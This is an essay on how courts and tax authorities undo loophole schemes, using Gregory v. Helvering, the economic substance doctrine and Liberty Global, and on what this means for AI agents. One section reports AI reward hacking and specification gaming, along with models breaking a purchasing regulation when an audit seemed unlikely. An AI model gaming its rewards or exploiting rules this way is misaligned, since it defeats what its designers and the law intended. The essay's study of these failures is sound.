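# How legal systems limit loophole exploitation after the fact, and whether the same can be done for AI agents

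## What is a loophole, and what is correction after the fact?

A loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its purpose that lets someone comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. Tax codes, contracts and regulations all have them. Legal systems mostly correct the results afterwards. Courts strike down schemes, tax authorities take money back, and legislatures amend the rules.

Suppose an office requires a manager's approval for any purchase above 5,000 dollars. An employee who wants 12,000 dollars' worth of furniture places three orders of 4,000 dollars with the same shop. Each order is below the limit, so none needs approval. But the office set the limit so that a second person would review large purchases before the money was spent, and nobody has reviewed this one. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General in Florida found this practice in recent audits, and its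 *Splitting Purchases* (2025) warns that it bypasses competitive bidding and senior review, and can lead to fraud and waste.

The employee has practised avoidance, which means arranging one's affairs within the wording of the rules. Evasion breaks the rules, usually by concealment or false statement. Placing one order for 12,000 dollars and altering the invoice to read 4,900 would have been evasion. The British tax authority, HMRC, makes the same distinction. Its guide *Introduction to tax avoidance* describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law", often through contrived transactions that serve little purpose except the tax advantage. The glossary to its *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines evasion as people or businesses deliberately not declaring what they owe, which is always illegal. Ordinary tax planning is neither avoidance nor evasion. Someone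 who saves in a tax-exempt account pays less tax, but Parliament created the account for that purpose, and HMRC's staff manual, *Avoidance Handling Process*, does not count it as avoidance.

Whether a scheme is avoidance or evasion depends on the rule's wording. Louisiana State University has a real 5,000-dollar limit, and LSU's *Split Purchasing* bans splitting outright, so the three furniture orders would clearly break the rules there. Where the wording is arguable, nobody may know whether a scheme is avoidance or evasion until a court rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls such contested cases "avoision".

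A limit of 5,000 dollars is a rule, because it fixes the content of the law in advance. The office could instead have chosen a standard, such as a duty to seek approval for any expense a reasonable employee would think large, and left somebody to judge afterwards what that meant. Lawyers describe content fixed before the conduct as ex ante and content fixed after it as ex post. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that rules typically take more work to create than standards but less to use, since under a standard each person must guess what the law requires before acting and an adjudicator must decide later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily learn what it requires.

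The same clarity helps the employee who splits the order, because anyone who knows the number 5,000 knows how small each order has to be. Under the reasonable-employee standard, splitting the order into three gains little. Samuel Buell, in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, observes that a law imposing penalties can give people both a reason to change their conduct to avoid the penalties and guidance on how to do it. Sometimes that change is successful deterrence, but the law fails when the new conduct undermines its aim as much as the old conduct did.

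### Why careful drafting does not close every gap

A better-drafted rule can still have loopholes. *Split Purchases*, a section of the US Army's rules on government purchase cards, forbids cardholders to break down a "known requirement" to stay under a limit, and defines the requirement as the total quantity and price known at the time of purchase. Without that definition, two honest orders in one week could look like an offence. In one of the Army's examples, a cardholder fills a 6,000-dollar request on Monday and a 5,000-dollar request from the same customer on Wednesday. This is not a split purchase, because on Monday the cardholder did not know about the second request. But a customer who wants 11,000 dollars' worth of goods could then send the request in two parts and not mention the second part in advance. The Army could add a clause about what customers know, but that clause would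 leave gaps too.

Aristotle gave the general reason in the fourth century BC. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that all law is universal, but that no universal statement is correct about some things. The legislator therefore writes what is right in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs and blames neither the law nor the legislator. His remedy is equity, "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". When the general words don't cover a case, whoever decides it should supply what the legislator would have written had he known of it. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. His equitable person is the opposite of a loophole user and tends to take less than a full share even with the law on their side.

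In Anglo-American law, equity more specifically means the part of the law that lets judges correct results when someone exploits the generality of legal rules. The legal scholar Henry Smith puts this task at the centre of a modern theory of equity.

Economists give further reasons why contracts have gaps, including cost. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars. The parties did not mean the farmer to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement states neither exception. Drafters fail to imagine some contingencies. They leave out others because a clause would cost too much to write or enforce, or because no court could verify whether the event had happened. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting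 to renegotiate or to have a judge with better information fill it.

Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, go further and prove that people can circumvent any reasonable legal system openly, without a lie or a breach. They model the law as a function L that picks out the legal options from whatever set of options a person has. Someone under deadly attack who could escape may not kill the attacker:

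L({kill, be killed, escape}) = {be killed, escape}

Without the escape route, killing becomes self-defence:

L({kill, be killed}) = {kill, be killed}

A person who wants to kill can therefore make the killing lawful by first removing the escape route. In other cases, adding an option makes an act lawful. Katz and Sandroni show that a legal system is immune to both moves only if it amounts to a single fixed ranking of all possible options, in which the legal choice is always the highest-ranked one available. Law that weighs harms cannot have that form. A person threatened with severe pain may either endure it or help with a bank robbery, so those two options must rank equal. The same person may choose between enduring the pain and losing a treasured manuscript, so those must also rank equal. Helping with the robbery would then rank equal to losing the manuscript, but no court would excuse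 a robbery committed to save a manuscript.

Rules against circumvention run into the same difficulty. If the law denies self-defence to anyone who removed an escape route, a schemer can choose a meeting place that never had one, and each time the ban is extended, the schemer can start a step earlier. A law that nobody could evade would have to make each act always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives, so it could not allow self-defence or duress as defences. This proof concerns what is possible, not how often people circumvent the law or how much harm that does, and Katz and Sandroni accept that rules against circumvention can reduce it.

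Leo Katz also rejects the usual definition of a loophole, arguing in *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) that most loopholes have nothing to do with a mismatch between text and purpose. Katz compares legal rules to voting rules, which a shrewd parliamentarian can exploit by controlling the agenda, and thinks the lawyer deserves no more blame than the parliamentarian. Katz's blog post *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* adds the example of observant Jews who have hired gentiles to turn on lights on the Sabbath, though they can hardly believe that God drafted the rule badly. The example shows that people who revere a rule may still work around it. Katz's objection is weaker for the furniture orders, where the office knows what its limit was for and can see that the orders defeated it. It has more force where a rule is a compromise between several aims, since a judge then has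 no single purpose to restore.

### Four corrections, and what "bounded" means

Legal systems correct the use of loopholes in four main ways:

- Anti-abuse doctrines are legal principles that deny the benefit of a transaction that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. Under such a doctrine the office would treat the three furniture orders as one order of 12,000 dollars. A general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR, is a statute that applies a doctrine of this kind across a whole tax system.
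- Adjudication is the decision of a particular dispute by a court or arbitrator, who settles what the wording meant and may hold the parties to a standard such as good faith.
- Enforcement with recovery means finding the scheme and taking back gains already made. At LSU, departments that split invoices risk having to pay them with non-university money. HMRC can demand the disputed tax up front, within 90 days.
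- Repeated amendment means patching the rule whenever someone finds a gap. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General recommends one such patch, an express ban on splitting.

These corrections often work together. A new ban on splitting stops the next employee, but recovering the money already spent on the furniture takes a separate correction. The time to correction runs from the first use of a loophole until using it no longer brings a benefit. In the office, it might last until the next audit.

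Losses from loopholes are bounded when they exist but do not grow so large that the system stops working. British tax is a rough example. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates that the tax gap, the share of tax due in theory that HMRC fails to collect, was 7.5% in 2005–06 and 6.4% in 2024–25. Over those years the value added tax gap fell from 14.1% to 6.6%, but the corporation tax gap rose from 15.6% in 2019–20 to 18.1% in 2024–25.

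HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the tax gap to avoidance, or 0.7 billion pounds in 2023–24. Most of the gap comes from carelessness, error, evasion and unpaid bills. But HMRC measures avoidance against the law in force at the time, so its figure probably excludes schemes that worked until Parliament changed the law. That makes it a poor guide to what the most successful loopholes cost.

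### AI agents and reward hacking

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments, submitting filings or changing code, with little or no human review of each step. Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task.

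*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. Players also earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. As in law, closing one loophole can lead to the exploitation of another. When researchers rewarded agents in the game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, the agents let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

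*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that none of this requires deception, and agents can try out variations orders of magnitude faster than people can. It also happens outside games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested exploited its instructions at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings, five of which were outside coding.

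An agent can also break a rule openly, without using a loophole. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a regulation requiring purchases above 1,000 dollars to go to environmentally certified vendors, which charged nearly twice as much. Given the regulation as a plain command, most models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Across all the experiments, the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases in which they violated it. Splitting the order into parts below 1,000 dollars would have exploited a loophole, but the models could only choose a vendor.

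Whether agents that hack rewards will also exploit laws depends partly on how similar reward functions and laws are. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) proposes that regulations are built like reward functions. Both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both only partly specify the intent behind them. If so, the kind of training that sent the boat into the lagoon could also lead a model to find loopholes in real rules. The paper examines this hypothesis in 72 simulated regulatory settings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had earlier compared reward functions to contracts. Designers of reward functions, like drafters of contracts, cannot think of every contingency, and engineers do not yet know how to implement some rewards, just as courts cannot verify some contract terms.

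Reward functions and legal rules also differ. A reward function supplies the goal itself, whereas a regulation mostly limits how people pursue goals they already have, such as getting furniture without a manager's questions. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) similarly cautions that legal rules create boundaries that officials can administer and are not only performance scores. People also bring their own interests to a contract, while an AI agent in principle shares the goal its designer gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this contrast is weaker than it looks, because a system trained on a flawed reward can still end up in conflict with its designer. They put more weight on the fact that law and custom supply many of the terms that parties leave out of a contract, whereas the agent in the boat race had only the score.

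## What decides how much a loophole costs before it is closed?

A loophole that one person uses once costs the public very little. The cost grows with the number of people who find the loophole worth using, the time they have before someone closes it, and the share of their gains that the authorities never recover. The worked examples show how much each factor matters, using illustrative amounts, probabilities and growth rates.

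### When a loophole is worth using

The starting point is an economic theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. The reasoning carries over to someone deciding whether to use a loophole, even though the scheme may turn out to be lawful. In money terms, the exploiter should go ahead if

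g > c + p(g + s)

Here g is the gain, c is the cost of design and advice, p is the chance that the authorities find the scheme and defeat it, and s is the penalty. An exploiter who loses has to hand back the gain and pay the penalty, so p multiplies both.

Suppose a scheme would save a company 1 million dollars in tax, and the authorities have a 70% chance of defeating it. If they do, the company owes the tax plus a 40% penalty, or 1.4 million dollars (real penalty rates vary, as the tax cases will show). Its expected loss is therefore 0.7 × 1.4 million, or 980,000 dollars. If lawyers and accountants charge 150,000 dollars, the total expected cost is 1.13 million dollars, which is more than the scheme would save. If an AI system does the same work for almost nothing, the total falls to about 980,000 dollars and the scheme becomes profitable, even though the law, the penalty and the number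 of inspectors have not changed.

With advice at 150,000 dollars, a penalty of about 21% of the gain would have been enough to deter the company. With free advice, the penalty would have had to be about 43%, so the adviser's fee provided roughly half of the deterrence that people might have credited to the penalty. If a failed scheme carries no penalty, free advice makes every scheme worth trying unless it is certain to fail, because the loser pays only what it already owed.

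Cheaper advice makes the most difference to small schemes. At these odds, the exploiter keeps an average of two cents of each dollar gained, before paying for advice. If advice costs 150,000 dollars, it is worth buying only for gains above 7.5 million dollars, but that threshold drops to 7,500 dollars if advice costs 150 dollars. Many people who could never have afforded a tax lawyer would then have a reason to look for loopholes.

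Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment affects offending more than its severity does. The exploiter's test gives the same result. Raising p by a tenth, from 0.70 to 0.77, adds 98,000 dollars to the scheme's expected cost, while raising the penalty by a tenth adds only 28,000, because p also determines how often the exploiter has to give back the original gain.

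### Why most gaps stay unused

If advice were the only cost, companies would probably exploit far more legal gaps than they do. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, notes that gaps and differences between laws are abundant around the world and asks why they are not exploited more. Much of the answer comes from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer's 2010 Texas Law Review article, *Regulatory Arbitrage*.

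Fleischer uses "regulatory arbitrage" to mean restructuring a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment. An early example comes from ancient Rome, where some small landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens banned this in 368. In the early 1980s the economist Joseph Stiglitz identified four techniques that would let investors avoid all tax on their investments and wages if capital markets were perfect.

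They are not perfect, and Fleischer thinks countless schemes that work on paper fail for that reason. Professional fees can be high. One New York tax lawyer spoke in 2007 of charging 900 dollars an hour, so 150,000 dollars would buy about 167 hours. But Fleischer says schemes more often fail because of other costs they create, which economists call frictions. These also count toward c, so free advice alone would not reduce c to zero. In the million-dollar example, any remaining friction above 20,000 dollars would make the scheme unprofitable again.

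Some frictions come from complexity. American start-ups with venture capital normally operate as corporations, although they would seem to pay less tax as partnerships. One reason is that every employee with a share in a partnership becomes a partner, and keeping an account for each soon overwhelms a small business. AI most clearly reduces this kind of friction, since an agent can keep hundreds of accounts and explain the structure to anyone who asks. It could also let companies build up more schemes than anyone can follow. Enron, the American energy company, set up so many off-balance-sheet vehicles that its own executives lost track of the overall structure, and it eventually collapsed. Its shareholders had tolerated the complexity for years, and Fleischer concedes that opacity restrains companies less than theory predicts.

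Agency costs arise because managers run companies with other people's money. A structure that hides the substance of a deal from the tax authority also hides it from shareholders, and managers can use the structure to enrich themselves. Fleischer reviews research which found that share prices fall less on news of tax avoidance at well-governed firms, and that privately held companies avoid more tax than public ones. It is unclear whether AI lowers this friction, because it could help shareholders read complicated accounts but could also help managers make them more complicated.

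Other schemes depend on trust. American tax law denies a deduction for a loss on shares that the seller buys back within thirty days, so an investor who wants both the deduction and the shares must risk a month of price changes. The investor could instead sell to a friend who informally promises to sell the shares back at the same price on day 31. The promise is unenforceable, so the friend has to be reliable. Similarly, hedge funds avoid being taxed as lenders by waiting about two days before buying their part of a new loan from a bank, and both sides honor the agreed terms without a contract. Banks would not offer this to a fund they didn't know. AI can draft the paperwork for such a scheme, but it cannot easily provide a trustworthy partner.

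Lawmakers can also add frictions deliberately. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors and dentists invested in partnerships that borrowed money to buy things like alpaca farms. Interest and depreciation produced paper losses, which the investors deducted from their other income. Congress responded by restricting the use of such losses by people who took no active part in the business. As Fleischer points out, spending ten hours a month at an alpaca farm is a real burden for a busy doctor. AI does not weaken this friction as long as the doctor has to put in the hours personally.

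Professional limits look more vulnerable. Elite law firms can charge high fees partly because regulators and clients trust their opinions, so partners watch one another and committees review new structures. Fleischer interviewed about a dozen lawyers and concluded that these limits were already weakening in 2010. Clients shopped around for favorable opinions, and more firms paid partners according to the business they brought in. Personal ethics restrained lawyers even less, and Fleischer was not sure he had ever met one who had qualms about regulatory arbitrage. A client can ask an AI system the same question in fifty different wordings without any partner risking a reputation on the answers, and although the developer also has a reputation to protect, it does not sign each opinion.

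Pollman adds that a company may lose public approval if people see the harm its schemes do, and that a company that moves to a country for its tax rate usually has to accept the country's other laws as well. Facebook found a way around this second limit. It had handled 1.5 billion users' data from Ireland, where corporate tax was low, but before a stricter European privacy law took effect, it changed its terms so that its American headquarters would handle their data instead. Working out which activities to place under which laws takes a great deal of analysis, so AI probably weakens this limit. Public anger may remain a stronger one, at least for companies that could lose customers.

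### Where deterrence is less predictable

The exploiter's test requires a known p, but a new scheme has no past cases to estimate it from. In the million-dollar example with free advice, the scheme pays at a p of 0.70 and loses money at 0.72, and no adviser can be that precise. Lawyers instead give opinions graded by confidence. One told Fleischer about warning a client that a "should" opinion, which is fairly confident, still had "a lot of hair on it". Clients tend to remember the grade and forget the warning. If they do, they underestimate p, and a penalty that is large enough in theory will not deter them.

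Risk aversion has the opposite effect. With free advice, the company has a 30% chance of keeping 1 million dollars and a 70% chance of losing 400,000. The average gain is 20,000 dollars, but many businesses would refuse that bet. A company could instead have its agents run a hundred separate schemes worth 10,000 dollars each. If the cases succeed or fail independently, the average total gain would be the same, with about a tenth of the variation. Splitting the bet this way doesn't reduce the risk if one court ruling can defeat all hundred schemes.

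An AI agent may not weigh the penalty at all. Stated odds can affect a model's choices, as in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto, Erol and Erol. But if an agent is trained only to increase this quarter's savings, a penalty that its owner pays three years later never enters its reward. Liu and colleagues found that reward training led models to discover regulatory loopholes in simulations, and that current safeguards gave only limited protection. If the agent doesn't weigh the penalty, the penalty has to deter the people who deploy the agent, and it does little if they are too poor to pay.

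### How the public's loss grows

The public's loss from a loophole is

loss = (1 − r) × total gains before closure

where r is the share of the gains that the authorities recover. The total covers every user from the first day until the loophole stops paying. Becker would subtract the offenders' gains to get the net damage to society, since much of the money only changes hands. But a treasury that has to pay for schools still has to find the missing money somewhere.

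The number of people using a loophole can grow quickly because their gains do not shrink as others join in. In financial markets, traders who exploit a price difference push the two prices together, which closes the opportunity. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect, so economically equivalent transactions can keep different prices because their regulatory costs differ. Loopholes also spread by imitation. One lawyer Fleischer interviewed said that the first thing people ask about a scheme is who else has done it.

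Suppose ten companies start using a loophole, each gains 1 million dollars a year, and the number of users doubles every year. If Parliament closes the loophole after four years, 160 companies will be using it by then, and together they will have gained about 216 million dollars. If the authorities recover 70% of that, the public loses about 65 million.

Now suppose AI agents find and copy the scheme, so the number of users doubles every week, and the authorities close the loophole in eight weeks. That is 26 times faster than in the four-year case, and very fast for any legal system. But by then 2,560 users have accumulated about 71 user-years of gains, a third of the earlier total. If the authorities took ten weeks, the total would be larger than in the four-year case.

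| Users double every | Gap closes after | Users at closure | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 4 years | 160 | 216 user-years |
| week | 4 weeks | 160 | 4 user-years |
| week | 8 weeks | 2,560 | 71 user-years |
| week | 10 weeks | 10,240 | 284 user-years |

With N users at the start, a doubling time D and a time to correction T, the general formula is

total use = N × D × (2^(T/D) − 1) / ln 2

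The ratio T/D is the number of doublings before closure. It matters most because it is an exponent, so each further doubling roughly doubles the loss. Better recovery has a weaker effect, since recovering half of all gains instead of none offsets only about one doubling. That makes up for a year's delay in closing the loophole if users double every year, but only a week's delay if they double every week.

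The number of people using a loophole cannot keep doubling for long. Ten users doubling weekly for six months would become about 670 million, far more than could use any real tax scheme. Once everyone who can use the loophole is using it, the loss grows at a constant rate. Weekly doubling is also an assumption. The frictions that Fleischer describes would slow many schemes, though they would have the least effect on schemes that need only a form and a bank account.

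Rapid growth also weakens deterrence. As a first approximation, Becker measures enforcement activity by the number of offences multiplied by the share that end in conviction, so the same amount of activity convicts a smaller share when there are more offences. An authority that can win 112 cases a year can defeat 70% of the schemes when there are 160 users, but only about 4% when there are 2,560. If advice is free, the penalty would then have to be about 22 times the gain to deter anyone. The authority can avoid this problem if a single ruling settles all the cases, which is more likely when the users have copied one scheme than when each has its own.

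### When odd cases become common

Lawmakers usually write rules for common conduct and standards for unusual conduct. Kaplow's cost comparison explains why this makes sense. The extra work of drafting a rule is worthwhile when the rule will govern many similar acts. When conduct is rare, a standard saves effort because nobody has to settle in advance the details of cases that may never arise.

Suppose a rule costs 500,000 dollars to draft and 100 dollars to apply to each case, while a standard costs 50,000 dollars to draft and 10,000 dollars per case. The rule becomes cheaper overall once there are more than 45 cases. If AI makes a rare scheme common, lawmakers can save money by replacing the standard with a rule for that scheme, though the new rule may have gaps of its own.

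Kaplow's argument helps less if AI produces many unusual cases that differ from one another. Suppose agents come up with 10,000 different schemes, each used only once. None is common enough to justify its own rule, but together they overwhelm the courts that apply the standard. Judging them individually would cost $100 million, and drafting a rule for each would cost $5 billion.

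## How do tax courts undo schemes that follow the letter of the law?

Tax courts can defeat a scheme without finding that anyone broke a rule. They decide what the taxpayer did in substance and tax that rather than its legal form. The leading American case, *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), concerned a company that existed for six days.

### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed her the shares as a dividend, she would have owed a much larger tax. The opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court sets out what she did instead:

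- On September 18, 1928, she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
- Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
- On September 24, she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares as its only assets.
- She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and, after subtracting part of her original cost, reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

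Gregory's tax saving rested on the Revenue Act of 1928, under which shareholders owed no tax when they received shares "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". The Act counted any transfer of assets from one company to another as a reorganization if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory's transaction met this definition because United had transferred assets to Averill, and Gregory, United's only shareholder, controlled Averill.

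The Commissioner of Internal Revenue taxed Gregory as though United had paid a dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals sided with her, but an appeals court reversed the board, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court. The justices accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. They set Gregory's motive aside and considered only whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". They read the definition together with the phrase about a plan and concluded that Congress meant transfers that reorganize a business. Averill had no business, and nobody intended it to have one. The justices called the undertaking "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

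The Court changed only Gregory's tax bill and left every step of the scheme in place. It accepted that Averill had been a valid corporation, and whoever bought the Monitor shares kept them. Tax schemes are therefore easier to correct than most other schemes, because the tax authority can take back the benefit without undoing deals that involve other people.

Lawyers can read the decision narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the justices interpreted the word "reorganization" and found that Gregory's steps did not amount to one. On the broad reading, courts may deny any tax benefit that Congress did not intend. American judges still disagree about which reading is correct, and in 2026 a refund claim of nearly $110 million depended on the answer.

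### Three American doctrines

American courts now use three overlapping doctrines against such schemes. Under one of them, substance over form, a court taxes what happened and ignores what the parties called it. In *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), a company had agreed to sell its apartment building when its lawyer warned of a large tax bill. The company then distributed the building to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same buyer on nearly the same terms. The Supreme Court taxed the company as the seller.

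The step transaction doctrine lets a court treat several formally separate steps as one. Courts use three tests to decide when to do this. The strictest requires a binding commitment, at the time of the first step, to take the later ones. The second requires that the steps were all parts of a plan to reach a particular end result. The third requires that the steps were so dependent on one another that the early ones would have been pointless without the rest. An auditor who adds up three furniture orders of 4,000 dollars reasons in much the same way.

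The economic substance doctrine reaches transactions that really happened, under accurate labels, but did nothing except reduce tax. In 2004, one federal court suggested that judges had no business using it against a taxpayer who had complied with the code. An appeals court set that decision aside, and in 2010 Congress put the doctrine into the tax code as section 7701(o). If the doctrine is relevant to a transaction, the transaction has economic substance only if it passes both limbs of a test:

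1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from those same effects.

Before 2010, some courts accepted transactions that passed only one of the test's two parts. Congress also addressed schemes that include a token chance of profit. A taxpayer can rely on expected profit only if its present value, after fees, is substantial compared with that of the expected tax benefit.

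The penalties are unusually strict. The Tax Adviser's *Penalties under codified economic substance doctrine upheld* explains that a taxpayer who fails the test owes the unpaid tax plus 20% of it, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the transaction. Taxpayers can avoid most tax penalties by showing that they acted in good faith and with reasonable cause, often by producing a lawyer's opinion. Congress removed that defense for this penalty, so the "should" opinions that Fleischer's lawyers wrote would not protect a client from it.

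### A worked example

Many real tax schemes have been designed to produce losses. Mondaq's *The Economic Substance Doctrine* lists several in which financial engineers at a large institution created a loss for an American taxpayer to offset an unrelated gain. The invented scheme below does the same more simply, under an invented tax code that taxes each bet only when somebody closes it.

A toolmaker sells a factory at a gain of $50 million and owes $10.5 million in tax at a 21% rate. In November it buys two opposite bets on the euro from a bank. If the euro rises, the first bet gains $50 million and the second loses $50 million; if the euro falls, the reverse happens. In December the toolmaker closes the losing bet and deducts the $50 million loss. It moves the winning bet to a foreign affiliate that pays no American tax, and the affiliate collects the $50 million in January. The bank charges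 $1 million. On its lawyers' advice, the toolmaker also places a small real bet with an expected profit of $100,000 so it can claim a business purpose.

Before tax, the whole arrangement should leave the group 900,000 dollars poorer:

−50 million + 50 million − 1 million + 0.1 million = −0.9 million

The bets cancel out, so the toolmaker's economic position has hardly changed and the scheme fails the first limb. It also fails the second, because the small bet's expected profit, even before the fee, is only about 1% of the tax saving, which is too little to count as a substantial purpose. The toolmaker loses the deduction and owes the original 10.5 million dollars plus interest, along with a penalty of 2.1 million if it disclosed the scheme or 4.2 million if it did not.

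A toolmaker expecting euros from customers could have bought just one bet, to protect itself against a fall in the euro. If the euro had risen instead, the company would have lost 50 million dollars on the bet. It could have deducted that loss because it had taken a real position for a business reason.

The result therefore depends on how much of the arrangement the court examines. A court that looks only at the losing bet sees a real loss of 50 million dollars. Rosenberg (2019), in *Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, argues that the choice of what to examine can decide a case, and that section 7701(o) left judges and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as free to make that choice as they were before.

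Even a 40% penalty does not deter everyone, because by the test in the previous section, the undisclosed scheme is still worth trying if the chance of defeat is below about 65%. That chance takes into account whether the IRS notices the scheme at all. Disclosing the scheme lowers the penalty, which raises the threshold to about 75%, but it also alerts the IRS to the scheme.

### When does economic substance apply?

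Congress wrote that the two-part test applies to any transaction to which the doctrine "is relevant". It did not define "relevant", and told courts to decide whether the doctrine was relevant as if section 7701(o) had never been enacted. The Tax Court had no occasion to interpret this provision for fifteen years, until a case about Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon.

In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), a U.S. Tax Court case, Patel had formed two small insurance companies, and his medical businesses paid them premiums. The businesses deducted the premiums, and insurers of this size could choose not to be taxed on premium income. The businesses paid the two insurers just over 4.5 million dollars. Over the same years, they also bought commercial policies against many of the same risks for no more than about 106,000 dollars a year. Half of each premium paid to Patel's insurers went into a supposed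 risk pool, and much of that came back within a year. Patel's assistant had asked in writing "what the max is that we can pay into the captive" (a captive is an insurer owned by those it insures).

According to the accounting firm RSM, the arrangement failed both limbs. The money went in a circle and the premiums were excessive, so Patel's economic position did not meaningfully change, and he had no genuine need for the insurance. The judges also held that relevance is a separate requirement, which a court must decide before applying the limbs. They found the doctrine relevant to Patel's deductions and upheld penalties. They also held that a taxpayer who wants the lower penalty rate must disclose the transaction when filing the return, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). In May 2026,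 Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reported that the same court had imposed the 40% rate on Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal-coating business who had also used small insurers.

The dispute over relevance mattered more in the case of Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 let American companies deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries. If a company sold a foreign subsidiary, the gain counted as a dividend up to the subsidiary's accumulated earnings. The Act also taxed many foreign earnings, but only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. A company could therefore build up earnings inside a subsidiary and sell it before that day. Nobody would pay tax on the earnings, but the company could still deduct its gain up to the amount of those earnings.

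The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) describes how the company did this with its Belgian subsidiary, Telenet. In December 2018, members of the group rearranged Telenet's legal form and capital in three steps, producing $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In a fourth step, they sold the stake in Telenet to Liberty Global's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The four steps took four days in total, and the company later claimed a deduction for the entire gain.

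Liberty Global had known that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively, and in 2019 the Treasury did. The company complied and paid, but two months later it filed an amended return and then sued for a refund of nearly 110 million dollars. A district court threw out the Treasury's regulation because officials had issued it without the required public consultation. The government then relied on the economic substance and step transaction doctrines. The court ruled for the government on economic substance without reaching the step transaction argument, so the scheme failed even though the regulation had been thrown out.

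The company admitted that its first three steps failed both parts of the doctrine's test. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to a taxpayer who had complied with the code's mechanical rules. In April 2026 two of the three appeal judges rejected this argument. Judge Michael Murphy, writing for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. Murphy also treated the four steps as a single transaction. He reasoned that if courts had to exempt every ordinary step, advisers would add ordinary steps to their schemes to protect them.

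Judge Allison Eid dissented, relying on the narrow reading of *Gregory*. In her view, the doctrine is relevant only where the tax benefit depends on an economic fact or the taxpayer's motive. Whether something is a "reorganization", a "loss" or "indebtedness" depends on such things, but the date on which a company sells a subsidiary does not. Eid pointed out that the government would have taxed Telenet's new earnings if the sale had come a few days later, so it could hardly call them artificial. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), the Supreme Court had also allowed a savings association to deduct losses it realized purely for tax reasons, because the losses themselves were real. Eid wrote that if Congress had left a gap, it was not the judges' job to fix its drafting errors.

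The toolmaker would lose under both Eid's test and Murphy's, since "loss" is on Eid's list. The results differ when Congress has written a mechanical provision, such as a last-day rule. Under Eid's test, taxpayers can tell in advance which provisions are safe to use mechanically, but advisers would then build their schemes from those provisions. Murphy's test covers such schemes, but it works only if judges can tell what Congress intended. That was easier than usual in Liberty Global's case, because the company never argued that Congress had wanted the result.

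On August 17, 2026, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting, so the April decision stands. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the decision gave no test for when the doctrine is relevant. Another firm, Davis Polk, sees a tension between the decision and *Patel*.

### General anti-avoidance rules in Canada, Britain and the European Union

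Many other countries have general anti-avoidance rules. Canada has had one since 1988. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), its Supreme Court set out three steps:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
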